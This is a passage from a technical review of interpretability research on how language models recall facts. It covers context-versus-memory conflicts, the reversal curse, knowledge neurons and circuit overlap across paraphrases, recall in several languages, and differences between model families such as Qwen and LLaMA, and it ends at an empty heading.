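The team then used direct logit attribution to find attention heads that favoured one answer over the other. In Pythia-1.4B, multiplying the output of a single "memory head" by −0.7, which reverses its contribution, raised the share of in-context answers from 26% to 86% and cut memorized answers from 43% to 4%.

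However, the head doesn't control factual recall in general. Its weights mostly promote geographical words, and the same intervention on CounterFact made both kinds of answer less common and invalid answers more common. When Yu, Merullo and Pavlick strengthened the head instead, memorized answers rose only to 50%.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the behavioural test on 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. They added five relations: athletes' sports, books' authors, companies' headquarters and founders, and countries' official languages. Larger models again tended to rely more on memory, but the effect of a country's frequency met the researchers' criteria in only 17 of the 31 models. The effect was absent in Qwen3-32B, the largest model.

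For some relations, the rate of memorized answers was low only because the model couldn't recall the fact. Even with no contradiction in the prompt, GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8B named none of the books' authors correctly. Capitals are a better test of the conflict between the prompt and the memorized answer, because all but the smallest models could usually recall them.

The researchers then kept the false statement about the capital and changed only the question, replacing it with "The capital of Poland is", "Poland's capital is", "I learned that the capital of Poland is" or "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Qwen3-14B gave the memorized answer 0% of the time with the original question, 71% with the plain unfinished sentence and 95% with "Of course". In the paper's abstract, the largest effect of phrasing is 80 percentage points, but it reached 95 in the comparison of all 31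 models. The GPT-2 models changed much less, by 7 to 16 points. In Pythia, the range grew from 23 points in the smallest model to 90 in the largest.

"Poland's capital is" is a poor test of word order because the false statement before it has already mentioned both Poland and its capital. With any of the five wordings, the model can therefore use the relation when it processes the second "Poland". Putting the subject first also stops the question from repeating the opening of the false statement word for word, which may make "London" harder to copy.

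Fouilhé and colleagues used plain text even for models trained to follow instructions or to reason, so that every model received the same input. They also limited generated answers to ten tokens. The results may differ in an ordinary chat or when a model can reason before answering.

### Has the mechanism changed?

A modest change in the balance between the same components could produce a jump from 0% to 95%, so the jump need not mean that the model has switched to another mechanism. Suppose "London" scores between 0.5 and 1.5 higher than "Warsaw" in every prompt, so the model always answers "London". If "Of course" adds 2 to the score of "Warsaw", the model will always answer "Warsaw", even though the same heads and MLP layers supply both answers.

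Fouilhé and colleagues looked inside the models with the logit lens and found that the preference for one answer became clear only in the second half of the layers. They applied the lens only to the original question, so they have no internal evidence about what the other wordings change. To show a change in mechanism, researchers would have to intervene on the same components under two wordings and find different effects.

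Li, Chen and Tong (2025), cited by Fouilhé and colleagues, found that heads that favour memory and those that favour the context can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. This suggests that a head's role can depend on the prompt, which would help explain why interventions on single heads don't generalize well.

The internal evidence about irrelevant text is better. The table shows how, in *The Intrusion Pathway*, different sentences placed before "The capital of Germany is" changed the score of "Berlin".

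| Preceding text | Change in the score of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

A sentence about computers can thus disrupt recall almost as much as a false statement about the capital. Across the tested models, the MLP layers still enriched the subject as usual, so the disruption seems to happen later. At the final token, certain attention heads shifted some of their attention from the question to the irrelevant text. These heads then added more to the scores of words like "Computers", but this had almost no direct effect on the score of "Berlin". That score fell mainly because the heads added less to it from the question's tokens.

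To test whether the later stages matter, the researchers replaced the outputs of the middle layers' attention heads at the final token with their outputs from a run without the irrelevant text. This restored 41 to 90% of the lost score. On four other tasks, including arithmetic problems and biomedical questions, blocking about ten heads from reading the added text recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy. The evidence suggests that irrelevant text weakens the contribution of particular heads without changing the order of the stages.

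This may help explain a surprising result from Fouilhé and colleagues. When they inserted 128 tokens about plant cells between the false capital and the question, the share of in-context answers in Pythia-2.8B rose from 29% to 93%. If the biology text weakens support for the memorized capital, the model should give the false one more often. But the same insertion lowered the share by 28 percentage points in Qwen3-4B and 39 in the smallest Ministral-3 base model, perhaps because it weakened the influence of the false statement instead.

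### Asking for the subject

Asking for the subject instead of the attribute is a larger change. A model that can name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother may not be able to say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this problem in *The Reversal Curse*. A model trained on "A is B" doesn't automatically learn "B is A".

The short form is slightly misleading because swapping the names doesn't always produce a valid question. "Tom Cruise is an actor" doesn't make Tom Cruise the only answer to "Which person is an actor?" *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the task with an inverse relation. A model that has learned A R B should be able to predict A from B and R⁻¹, as with "mother of" and "child of" when the mother has one child.

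Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They used 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, each in 30 wordings. The training data also contained other facts in both orders, so the model could learn that such sentences are reversible.

| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
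|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the model had learned a fact with the name first and was then given the description, it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. This is stronger evidence that the model hadn't learned the reverse fact than zero accuracy alone, since a model could learn the reverse fact too weakly to produce the right answer.

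The evidence from real facts is less direct. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent in the resulting pairs, it named the child only 33% of the time. The researchers didn't know how often each order appeared in its training data, and GPT-4 may have learned to withhold information about private individuals. But Llama-1 models without that kind of training showed a similar gap.

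The reversal curse applies to facts stored in the weights. When "A is B" appears in the prompt, models can usually infer "B is A", because later tokens can attend to both names directly.

### One-way lookup

Berglund and colleagues suggest an explanation that fits the three-step account. Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" rewards the model for predicting the mother from the son. Training can achieve this by changing the MLP layers so that they add her name to the vector at "Cruise". The example doesn't reward adding his name to the vector at "Pfeiffer", where the model would need it to answer the reverse question.

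Theoretical work supports this in simplified models. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) shows that training in one direction hardly changes the weights for the other, and the study found the same pattern in a 24-layer transformer trained on artificial data. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a more exact result. In that model, one block of a weight matrix stores the forward links and another would store the reverse links. Training only on forward facts leaves the second block at zero, so for every wrong answer a to a reverse question,

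score(right answer) − score(a) = 0

All the candidates tie, much as the right name and a random name did in GPT-3.

If this explanation is correct, training a model to predict the subject should teach it the reverse fact. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both directions, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, and the models did much better on reversed questions. The training objective also matters. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which has a different objective from Llama, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%.

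Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that training a model to restore hidden words in a fact can teach it to answer some reversed questions, but only if the hidden words sometimes include the subject. This held both for a model that can read in both directions and for a left-to-right model that first sees the incomplete fact. When the subject was always visible, accuracy on reversed questions fell to 0% in all three datasets where they could test this.

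| Dataset | Reads in both directions | Left to right, with hidden words | Subject never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

For the nonsense words and celebrities, the gaps between the first two columns don't show the effect of the training method alone, because the researchers compared BERT-Large with the much newer Gemma-3 4B.

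*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) proposes a different explanation, that a model may represent a person differently when it reads the name as a subject than when it predicts the name as an answer. The representations of different people may also be entangled. Model designs that reduce these problems overcame the curse in the study's experiments, but they relied on advance knowledge of where each concept appears. Both this explanation and one-way lookup could be true, since inconsistent representations would make it harder for learning a fact in one direction to help with recalling it in the other.

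A model may answer both questions without having joined the two directions into one fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the successful models' inner MLP states for the forward and reverse versions of 20 facts and found them far apart. They then trained a linear probe to identify whether a step from one fact led to its reverse or to some other fact. In the left-to-right model, the probe couldn't separate reversals from steps to unrelated facts. In the model that reads both ways, it mostly confused reversals with steps to other facts about the same subject. The models seem to have learned two separate entries, although a linear probe would miss a more complicated link between them.

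## Do paraphrases of one question use the same neurons and circuits?

If a model stores a fact in a few neurons, those neurons should matter for every wording of the question. Researchers use the term "knowledge neurons" for MLP neurons that an attribution method marks as responsible for expressing a fact. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) argue that these neurons are often tied to one wording of the question rather than to the fact. They call this query localization.

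### Comparing neurons across wordings

To find the knowledge neurons for a query, the team raised each neuron's activation from 0 to its normal value w in 20 steps. At each step they measured how steeply the probability P of the right answer changed:

attribution = w × mean of (dP/dw)

Chen and colleagues identified knowledge neurons in GPT-2, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B for facts from 36 ParaRel relations, each of which has several wordings. They counted a neuron as a knowledge neuron for a query if its attribution exceeded a cut-off. Two wordings about Suleiman I, whose position was shah, activated much the same neurons, while two wordings about the German mayor Christoph Ahlhaus activated different ones.

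A consistency score measures the overlap for each fact. The strict version divides the number of neurons found for every wording by the number found for at least one. The relaxed version has the same denominator but counts neurons found for at least two wordings in the numerator. Suppose three paraphrases give the sets {a, b, c}, {b, c, d} and {d, e}. Of the five neurons, none is in all three sets, so the strict score is 0. Three (b, c and d) are in two sets, so the relaxed score is 3/5.

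Chen and colleagues used the relaxed score to allow for localization errors, and classed a fact as inconsistent if it scored below 0.1. They repeated the analysis with three localization methods.

| Model | Inconsistent facts, by method | Inconsistent by all three methods | Average score of consistent facts | Average score of inconsistent facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44–47% | 42% | 0.21–0.25 | 0.03 |
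| LLaMA2-7B | 60–61% | 55% | 0.20–0.21 | 0.04 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 82–85% | 77% | 0.16–0.19 | 0.03 |

They also tried cut-offs chosen automatically to separate two groups of facts, which gave averages from 0.14 to 0.30 for consistent facts. Even for these facts, most of the neurons appeared for only one wording.

### How much of the difference is noise?

Such low scores for the "consistent" facts suggest that the method may be noisy. Noise could make a fact count as inconsistent even if the same neurons always express it. Suppose the same ten neurons express a fact in all five of its wordings. For each wording, the method finds a random half of them and adds 15 irrelevant neurons, different ones each time. About eight of the ten shared neurons will turn up at least twice, but the five sets together will contain about 85 neurons. The relaxed score is then just under 0.1, so the fact counts as inconsistent.

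Ruling this out requires knowing how consistent the method's results are when the wording barely changes, for example when "Fact:" is added to the start of the prompt. A score of 0.17 would be close to the maximum if such trivial changes gave 0.2, but very low if they gave 0.9. Chen and colleagues don't report this baseline. They report a highly significant difference between the two groups of facts, but they had used the same score to divide the facts into those groups. The agreement between the three methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all three are variants of the same gradient calculation. Their results matched on which facts were inconsistent, but they may not have found the same neurons.

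The models may not recall some of the facts correctly. One analysis of LLaMA3-8B covers all 27,610 facts in the dataset, and the model probably gets some of them wrong. For those facts, the method looks for neurons that support an answer the model wouldn't give.

There is better evidence that some of the differences are real. Suppressing or strengthening a query's own knowledge neurons greatly changed the probability of its answer. For inconsistent facts, changing the neurons found for the other wordings had a considerably smaller effect, even when the researchers changed all of them together. In the invented example, the other four sets would contain about nine of the ten shared neurons, so changing them should have worked at least as well. However, the comparison favours the query's own neurons, because the method selected them for their effect on that prompt. Chen and colleagues also found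 that editing the neurons for one wording carried over less well to other wordings when the fact was inconsistent.

The researchers suggest that attention selects which neurons express the fact. When they weakened the strongest attention scores, the query's own knowledge neurons became less active, while the neurons for other wordings changed little. This would also happen if some of these neurons just respond to words that attention brings in from the prompt. The neurons would then differ between wordings because the words differ, even if the model looked up the fact in the same way.

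### Circuits for one task in different templates

Most other comparisons of paraphrases concern circuits. A typical method treats the model as a network in which the nodes are attention heads and MLP layers and the edges are the connections between them. It compares pairs of prompts such as "The book on the table" and "The books on the table", and estimates how much each edge contributes to the model's preference for a singular or plural verb. The edges with the largest estimated contributions form the circuit. To compare two circuits, researchers usually calculate their Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

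Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separate two reasons why this index might be low. Resampling variance is the change in a circuit when researchers trace it again with new prompts of the same kind, and rephrasing variance is the change when they reword the prompts.

Part of the resampling variance comes from how the method scores edges. The standard rule multiplies the total change in an edge's signal by an average gradient, while Wu and colleagues add up the effect of each small change:

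standard score = (a_end − a_start) × mean of gₖ

new score = Σₖ gₖ (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

Here aₖ is the signal at step k on the way from one prompt to the other, and gₖ is how steeply the outcome changes with the signal at that step. Suppose t goes from 0 to 1. One edge has the signal t² and adds the square of that signal to the outcome. Another has the signal t and adds 0.9 times that signal. The first edge changes the outcome by 1 and the second by 0.9. The standard rule scores them 0.67 and 0.9, which reverses their order, while the new rule gives the correct values. When the researchers traced circuits on four separate samples of 1,000 prompts, the new rule's circuits were at least as stable as the standard rule's, and often more stable.

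Rephrasing a prompt can change which circuit a model uses. Wu and colleagues traced a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts written in different templates. The circuits formed two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Noise can't easily explain this, because it would also have reduced the overlap within the groups.

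But the templates differ in grammar as well as wording. In "The authors near the guards", the verb has to agree with the first noun. In "The authors that the guard", it has to agree with "guard", which is also the final token, so no attention head has to move the noun's number from an earlier token. This difference could produce two groups of circuits even if rewording alone had little effect.

Wu and colleagues also found that circuits depended on the template when a model had to work out who receives an object (the Mary and John example) or complete a range of years with a later year. They list only one sentence frame for the years task, so that result is weak evidence about paraphrases. None of the three tasks involves recalling a fact about a named subject. The researchers conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task because the number of templates is unlimited.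 That is a broad conclusion to draw from these tasks, which were tested mostly in two small models.

### Rewording an instruction

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied something closer to ordinary paraphrasing in larger models. They traced circuits in models that rate texts from 1 to 5, for example on how grammatical a sentence is. They then reworded the question "On a scale of 1 to 5, how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" as "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence on a scale from 1 to 5." In a second version, they also renamed the labels in the prompt, for example changing "Sentence:" to "Input:".

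The table shows the Jaccard index for circuits of 100 edges. The first column of results compares two halves of the data with the same wording, so it measures resampling variance. The overlap expected by chance is below 7%.

| Model and task | Same wording, two halves of the data | Reworded instruction | Reworded instruction and new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 76% | 68% | 50% |
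| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity of two sentences | 75% | 60% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whether one sentence implies another | 62% | 74% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammar | 35% | 56% | 34% |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity of two sentences | 77% | 59% | 46% |
| Gemma-3-12B, whether one sentence implies another | 65% | 54% | 43% |

The average overlaps are 65%, 62% and 42%, so rewording the instruction changed the circuits about as much as resampling the data did. Renaming the labels changed them more. For the similarity task in Qwen, the circuits before and after renaming overlapped no more than circuits for two different rating tasks often do (24 to 49%).

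The comparison probably slightly understates how much rewording matters. The original and reworded prompts contain the same sentences, which makes their circuits more alike, while the two halves of the data contain different sentences and fewer of them. For the similarity task, rewording lowered the overlap well below the split-half figure in both models.

The overlap also depends on whether we compare the circuits' components or the connections between them, called edges. After the labels changed, the circuits still shared 51 to 66% of their attention heads and MLP layers, compared with 32 to 50% of their edges. The circuits thus seem to contain many of the same components but connect them differently.

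The tracing method can affect which circuit is found as much as the wording does. Feldhus and colleagues used the same prompts with two versions of a method, which differed in how they calculated gradients, and the resulting 200-edge circuits shared an average of 42% of their edges. Neither version's circuits shared more than 5% of their edges with those from a method that tests edges one at a time, but that comparison used only ten pairs of prompts.

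### A common core of edges

Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, traced circuits for single prompts. In GPT-2 small, they compared seven circuits of 500 edges for the task with Mary and John. One came from an original prompt, five from what they call its paraphrases, and one from the average over 1,000 prompts. All seven shared 66 edges. Across their prompts, the average Jaccard index was about 0.3, so two circuits of this size would share about 230 edges, compared with about eight for two random sets of 500 edges.

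For this task, however, the "paraphrases" are other prompts from the same dataset, with different names, places and objects. The shared edges therefore show that the model handles similar problems in partly the same way, but they don't show how much of the remaining difference comes from wording.

Another of their results suggests that part of this difference is noise. A circuit traced on a prompt sometimes failed to reproduce the model's behaviour on that prompt, while circuits traced on its paraphrases succeeded. In a method based on this finding, Wu and Barez traced circuits for a prompt and nine paraphrases, tested all ten on the original prompt, and kept the best.

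They tried it on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with real paraphrases written by GPT-4o. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the best circuits with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the model's edges, recovered about 60% of its behaviour on the original question. Circuits traced only on the original question needed about 200,000 edges to do as well. Choosing the best of ten circuits explains some of the gain. But the gain was smaller when the researchers created the nine alternatives by adding random noise to the edge scores, so the paraphrases seem to help identify which edges matter.

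Many of these questions, including those on medicine and astronomy, require stored knowledge. But the model only has to choose the letter of an answer already in the prompt, which may work differently from completing "The capital of France is".

### Evidence from factual prompts

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, provide more direct evidence on facts. Their twelve tasks for GPT-2 small include countries' capitals, people's countries and people's professions, with 100 items per task and five paraphrases of each item. For each prompt, they calculated a gradient that shows how changing each of the model's weights would affect its error on the task. They then compared how far apart these gradients were for paraphrases and for different items:

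ratio = average distance between paraphrases of one item / average distance between items

A low ratio means that prompts about the same fact have similar gradients, whatever the wording.

| Task | Ratio | Average agreement between paraphrases on the direction of change |
|---|---|---|
| Country and capital | 0.21 | 86% |
| Person and country | 0.29 | 86% |
| Person and profession | 0.29 | 85% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.19 | 87% |
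| Who receives the object | 0.57 | 81% |
| Colours of objects | 0.81 | 77% |

The last column, converted from the study's own measure, shows the average share of the five paraphrases that agree on whether a weight should go up or down. This share would be 69% if the directions were random.

The three factual tasks have fairly low ratios, and the true ratios may be lower. Zhang and colleagues averaged the gradients of the five paraphrases before comparing different items, but compared the paraphrases with one another without averaging. Averaging removes noise, which reduces the measured distance between items and so raises the ratio.

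These results are evidence against each wording of a fact depending on an entirely separate set of weights, but they don't show that the wordings share a circuit. Paraphrases of a question about France have the same subject and answer, while the questions about France and Japan differ in both. This alone would make the gradients for paraphrases more alike. Gradients also show which weights could change the answer, and the model may rely on different weights to produce it.

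The study averages over five paraphrases before it identifies a circuit, so it doesn't compare circuits for different wordings. It finds a very small set of attention heads that raises the correct answer's score on questions about both capitals and people's countries, with almost no effect on the other tasks. Because of the averaging, it is unclear whether these heads matter for all five wordings or only some.

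### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison needs a split-half baseline. For capitals, one could trace "The capital of {} is" separately on two halves of the countries, then compare each circuit with one traced on "The capital city of {} is" using the other half. Different countries in every comparison would prevent shared subjects from inflating the overlap between wordings. The results could then go on a common scale:

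adjusted overlap = (overlap between wordings − chance) / (overlap within one wording − chance)

An adjusted overlap of 1 means that rewording changes the circuit no more than resampling does. For the similarity task in Qwen, if chance overlap is 5%, the adjusted overlap is about 0.78 with the reworded instruction and 0.38 with the new labels.

Random edges are a fairly weak baseline, because some edges help with almost any prompt. Comparing circuits for different tasks shows how much of the overlap is specific to one task. Wu and colleagues found that in models trained to have very few non-zero weights, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks.

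The circuits also need to be the same size. If a circuit of 200 edges lies within one of 1,000, their Jaccard index is only 0.2. Large circuits, in contrast, overlap more by chance, and two random circuits that each contain half of a model's edges have an index of about 0.33. Chen and colleagues selected every neuron above a cut-off, so their sets could differ in size between wordings, which alone can lower the consistency score.

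Researchers can test whether two circuits do the same job by checking whether a circuit found with one template works in another. Even a fair measure of overlap can't show this. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) ran this test for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B. Using only sentences such as "The key to the cabinet", they found that 18 neurons and one attention head carried most of the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. They report that the same circuit also worked in sentences with relative clauses, sentences with nothing between the subject and the verb, and text from Wikipedia.

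This suggests that a circuit for agreement can depend less on its template than Wu and colleagues' results imply. However, the models and the kinds of circuit differ. Most of Yao and colleagues' constructed sentences also put other words between the subject and its verb, so they may not include the grammatical contrast that could have produced Wu and colleagues' two groups.

One of Yao and colleagues' measures would also suit facts. Let G be the log of the probability of "Paris" divided by that of "Tokyo". A researcher could find a circuit with "The capital of {} is", then run "The capital city of France is" with the circuit's activations replaced by those from the same prompt about Japan:

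sufficiency = (G_France − G_swapped) / (G_France − G_Japan)

If G is 4 for France, −4 for Japan and −2 after the swap, the circuit accounts for 6/8, or 75%, of the difference between the two countries. Both templates name the relation before the subject, so the causal mask allows the same order of processing in each.

Such scores become unstable when the model barely distinguishes the two prompts, because the denominator is close to zero. For one agreement prompt, Wu and colleagues found that the error, which should be close to 0, was 0.27 for a circuit with 31 edges but about 80 for a larger one. Summing the differences over many countries before dividing would make the test more reliable.

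If two circuits share few edges but each works for both wordings, the model may have several ways to reach the answer, or the tracing method may have found different parts of one larger circuit. If each circuit works only for its own wording, that is stronger evidence that the model recalls the fact differently for each. Franco and colleagues' results suggest that even matching circuits can perform different computations, so activations copied from one wording might still fail in the other.

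## Do the findings hold in other languages and other model families?

Translating a question seems to affect a model's answer more than rewording it in the same language. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) asked GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, 250 questions about obscure facts. Across 11 English wordings of each question, the model answered 70 questions correctly every time and 76 only some of the time. Across versions in 31 languages, it answered none correctly every time and 158 some of the time. Part of the gap arises because more versions give the model more chances to fail.

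### The standard account in eleven languages

*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) tested the standard account in English and ten other languages, including Arabic, Korean, Russian and Turkish. The three models tested have 3.7 to 9 billion parameters. XGLM and EuroLLM are decoder-only, meaning they process text from left to right, like GPT-2. mT5 has an encoder that reads the whole prompt in both directions and a decoder that writes the answer while attending to the encoder's output.

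As usual, the researchers kept only facts that a model got right. EuroLLM got 2,332 facts right in English but only 31 in Persian. The researchers therefore dropped Hebrew, Japanese and Persian for both decoder-only models, and Korean for XGLM. The evidence for Hebrew, Japanese and Persian thus comes only from mT5.

Causal tracing showed the early MLP site at the last subject token in EuroLLM and mT5, with similar patterns across languages. XGLM had no such site, even in English, so whether the site appears seems to depend on the model and not the language. In all three models, both late MLP layers and late attention layers mattered, whereas Meng and colleagues had found that mainly attention mattered in the late layers of GPT-2 XL.

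In attention knockout experiments, information about the subject reached the final token mostly in later layers, as in GPT-2. The non-subject tokens fit the standard account less well. In XGLM, they mattered most in early layers but stayed important through the last layer. In EuroLLM and mT5, they mattered in both early and late layers. These tokens express the relation, but they also indicate which language the answer should be in, and knockout can't separate the two effects.

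Languages differ most clearly in which component extracts the answer. In the decoder-only models, attention did most of the extraction for English prompts, but MLP layers at the final token did much of it for most other languages. The researchers checked that these MLP layers weren't just repeating an answer that attention had already extracted. The component that extracts the answer can therefore change with the language within a single model, though the broad order of stages stays much the same. In mT5, the decoder's attention to the encoder did most of the extraction.

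### Relation first, then language

Fierro and colleagues then used activation patching to find out at which layer the final token's state starts to determine the answer's language. They took this state from an English prompt and inserted it at the same layer while the model processed a prompt in another language. The table gives two examples, both with the English prompt "France's capital is".

| Receiving prompt | Answer after patching | What the inserted state controls |
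|---|---|---|
| "El idioma oficial de Francia es" (France's official language is) | "París" | The relation, but not the language |
| "La capital de Alemania es" (Germany's capital is) | "Berlin", not the Spanish "Berlín" | The language, but not which country's capital |

In XGLM and EuroLLM, inserted English states from the middle layers often produced answers like "París". Those from somewhat later layers, just before extraction began, produced answers like "Berlin". The relation therefore reaches the final token before the language does. The English states also worked with subjects named in other languages, so the models seem to represent subjects and relations in a largely shared form.

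mT5 rarely gave answers like "París". Its final token gained control of the relation in layers 15 to 21 and of the language in layers 15 to 19, so there was no clear gap. Fierro and colleagues suggest that the decoder has no reason to collect the two at different times, because every decoder layer can read the same finished encoder output.

The order may also depend on the task. In an earlier study of translation prompts, Dumas and colleagues concluded that the output language comes first.

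### Does recall pass through English?

*Paths Not Taken* proposes a more specific route, in which a model answers a Japanese question by recalling the answer in English and then converting it to Japanese. The researchers tested Llama-3.2-3B on 477 facts in each of six languages (English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish), for a total of 2,862 prompts across ten relations.

Logit lens results support this account for the answers the model got right. At the final token, the English answer began to rise around layer 10 and on average ranked first at layer 21. The answer in the prompt's language overtook it only in the last layers.

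The model was right only 21.3% of the time. In 21.7% of its errors, the correct English answer appeared but the model failed to convert it. In the other 78.3%, the correct English answer never ranked first.

Conversion seems to fail for some reason other than an inability to translate, since the model translated the same answers correctly 56.1% of the time when asked directly. Layers 22 to 27 contributed most in both tasks, but their MLP activations were only partly alike (an average cosine similarity of 0.5, where 1 means the same direction). The researchers calculated the average difference between the final token's states in translation prompts and in recall prompts, then added this vector at layer 21. Among prompts where the correct English answer had appeared, the share with a correct final answer rose from 40% to 68%.

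For the other errors, they checked whether the English word for the relation, such as "religion", became the top word at the final token in the middle layers. At layer 16, it did for 43% of English prompts but only 33% of prompts in other languages. They averaged the final token's states over prompts with five worked examples, doubled the average and added it at layer 3. The relation's name and the correct English answer then both appeared more often.

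Together, the two vectors raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points, and by 37.6 points in the language where the model had done worst. They worked better than asking the model to translate the question into English, answer it and translate the answer back. Fine-tuning and putting five worked examples in the prompt both gave higher accuracy overall than the vectors.

The gains show that the model could recall and express more facts than its answers suggested. They are weaker evidence that the model must go through English, because both vectors are averages over several languages and could help in other ways. The logit lens also can only describe a state with words from the vocabulary. If the model represents Buddhism in a language-neutral form, "Buddhism" may still be the nearest word because most of the training text was in English.

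Fierro and colleagues' patching results also complicate the idea that models convert the answer into the target language at the end. If the final token held the answer "Paris" before receiving an instruction to use Spanish, moving that state into "La capital de Alemania es" should produce "París", but it seldom did. The two studies are compatible if the final token already holds the target language when the English answer appears, because a state from an English prompt would then also carry the instruction to answer in English. The models may also differ, since XGLM and EuroLLM were built to be multilingual.

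Training data seems to affect how often models use English internally when writing in other languages. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four larger models write sentences and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared inside the model first. For Mandarin, which shares no spellings with English, it appeared first for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. Aya's developers trained it on 23 languages, the most of the four. The English equivalent appeared first much more often for nouns and verbs than for grammatical words.

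Schut and colleagues also found that vectors calculated from English text were better at steering sentences towards a topic, even when the output was in another language. This suggests that the special role of English isn't just a result of how the logit lens labels states, though choosing a topic isn't the same as recalling a fact. For country capitals, causal tracing pointed to similar layers in every language tested. Averaging the states for the same fact in two languages usually preserved the right answer.

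The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reaches a different conclusion, based on research that traces features through a model. It describes a shared, language-neutral space in the middle layers and presents it as a basic property of language models, not just a result of English-heavy training. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because a shared space could still lie nearer to English than to other languages.

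A model that answers correctly in another language may not have transferred the fact from English. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) points out that an English–Persian model could instead have learned the fact directly from Persian text or guessed it from shallow cues. The study changes the training data to block both of these alternatives. The experiments above used models that were already trained and had no such control.

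### Is Qwen different?

Choe and colleagues compared 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters, using 100 CounterFact facts that the models recalled correctly. Their first of three tests was causal tracing at the last subject token. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, restoring early MLP layers helped most, but in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, restoring early attention layers had the larger effect.

The second test gave a different result. Like Meng and colleagues, the researchers restored a state but kept one component noisy in the layers where that component's effect was most concentrated. The table shows how much of the restoration effect this removed.

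| Model | Attention kept noisy | MLP kept noisy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, Qwen depends on its MLP layers about as much as LLaMA does. Choe and colleagues give this result less weight because information can bypass a blocked attention layer. The third test used a version of Geva and colleagues' attributes rate, the share of top-scoring words at the last subject token that relate to the subject. Removing early attention outputs at that token substantially reduced this share in Qwen.

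The test results are compatible if early attention in Qwen supplies information that the MLP layers then process. Restoring the attention output would improve recall and removing it would impair recall, but recall would still depend on the MLP layers. Detokenization fits this pattern, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the attention effect remained when Choe and colleagues repeated the first test with single-token subjects.

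Qwen models with 336 and 1,920 attention heads both relied on early attention, while LLaMA-3.1-8B, with 1,024, did not, so the number of heads doesn't explain the difference. Attention type and vocabulary size don't explain it either, since LLaMA and Qwen use the same type of attention and have vocabularies of similar size. The width of the MLP layers also didn't predict which models relied on early attention.

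The DeepSeek models are Qwen and LLaMA models with further training, and they mostly behaved like the models they came from. The pattern therefore seems to be set before that training, but the comparison didn't control for the original training data, so the pattern could come from the architecture, that data or both. There were also exceptions within families. Early attention mattered in GPT-2 Large, and in LLaMA-3.2-3B the third test pointed to attention as well.

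*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) found a smaller difference between Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. Causal tracing showed that the early MLP layers at the last subject token were the main early site in both models. Qwen also had a secondary contribution from early attention. Early attention thus probably matters more in Qwen than in LLaMA without replacing the MLP layers.

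Other work suggests that the stages occur in a shared order. Agarwal found that the relation takes control before the subject in Llama, Qwen and Phi models. Niwa and colleagues found the same order in how four models use a year in the prompt, and Hochman and colleagues found redundant paths in both LLaMA and Qwen. All of these results are compatible with differences in which component does the early work.

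### Diffusion and state-space models

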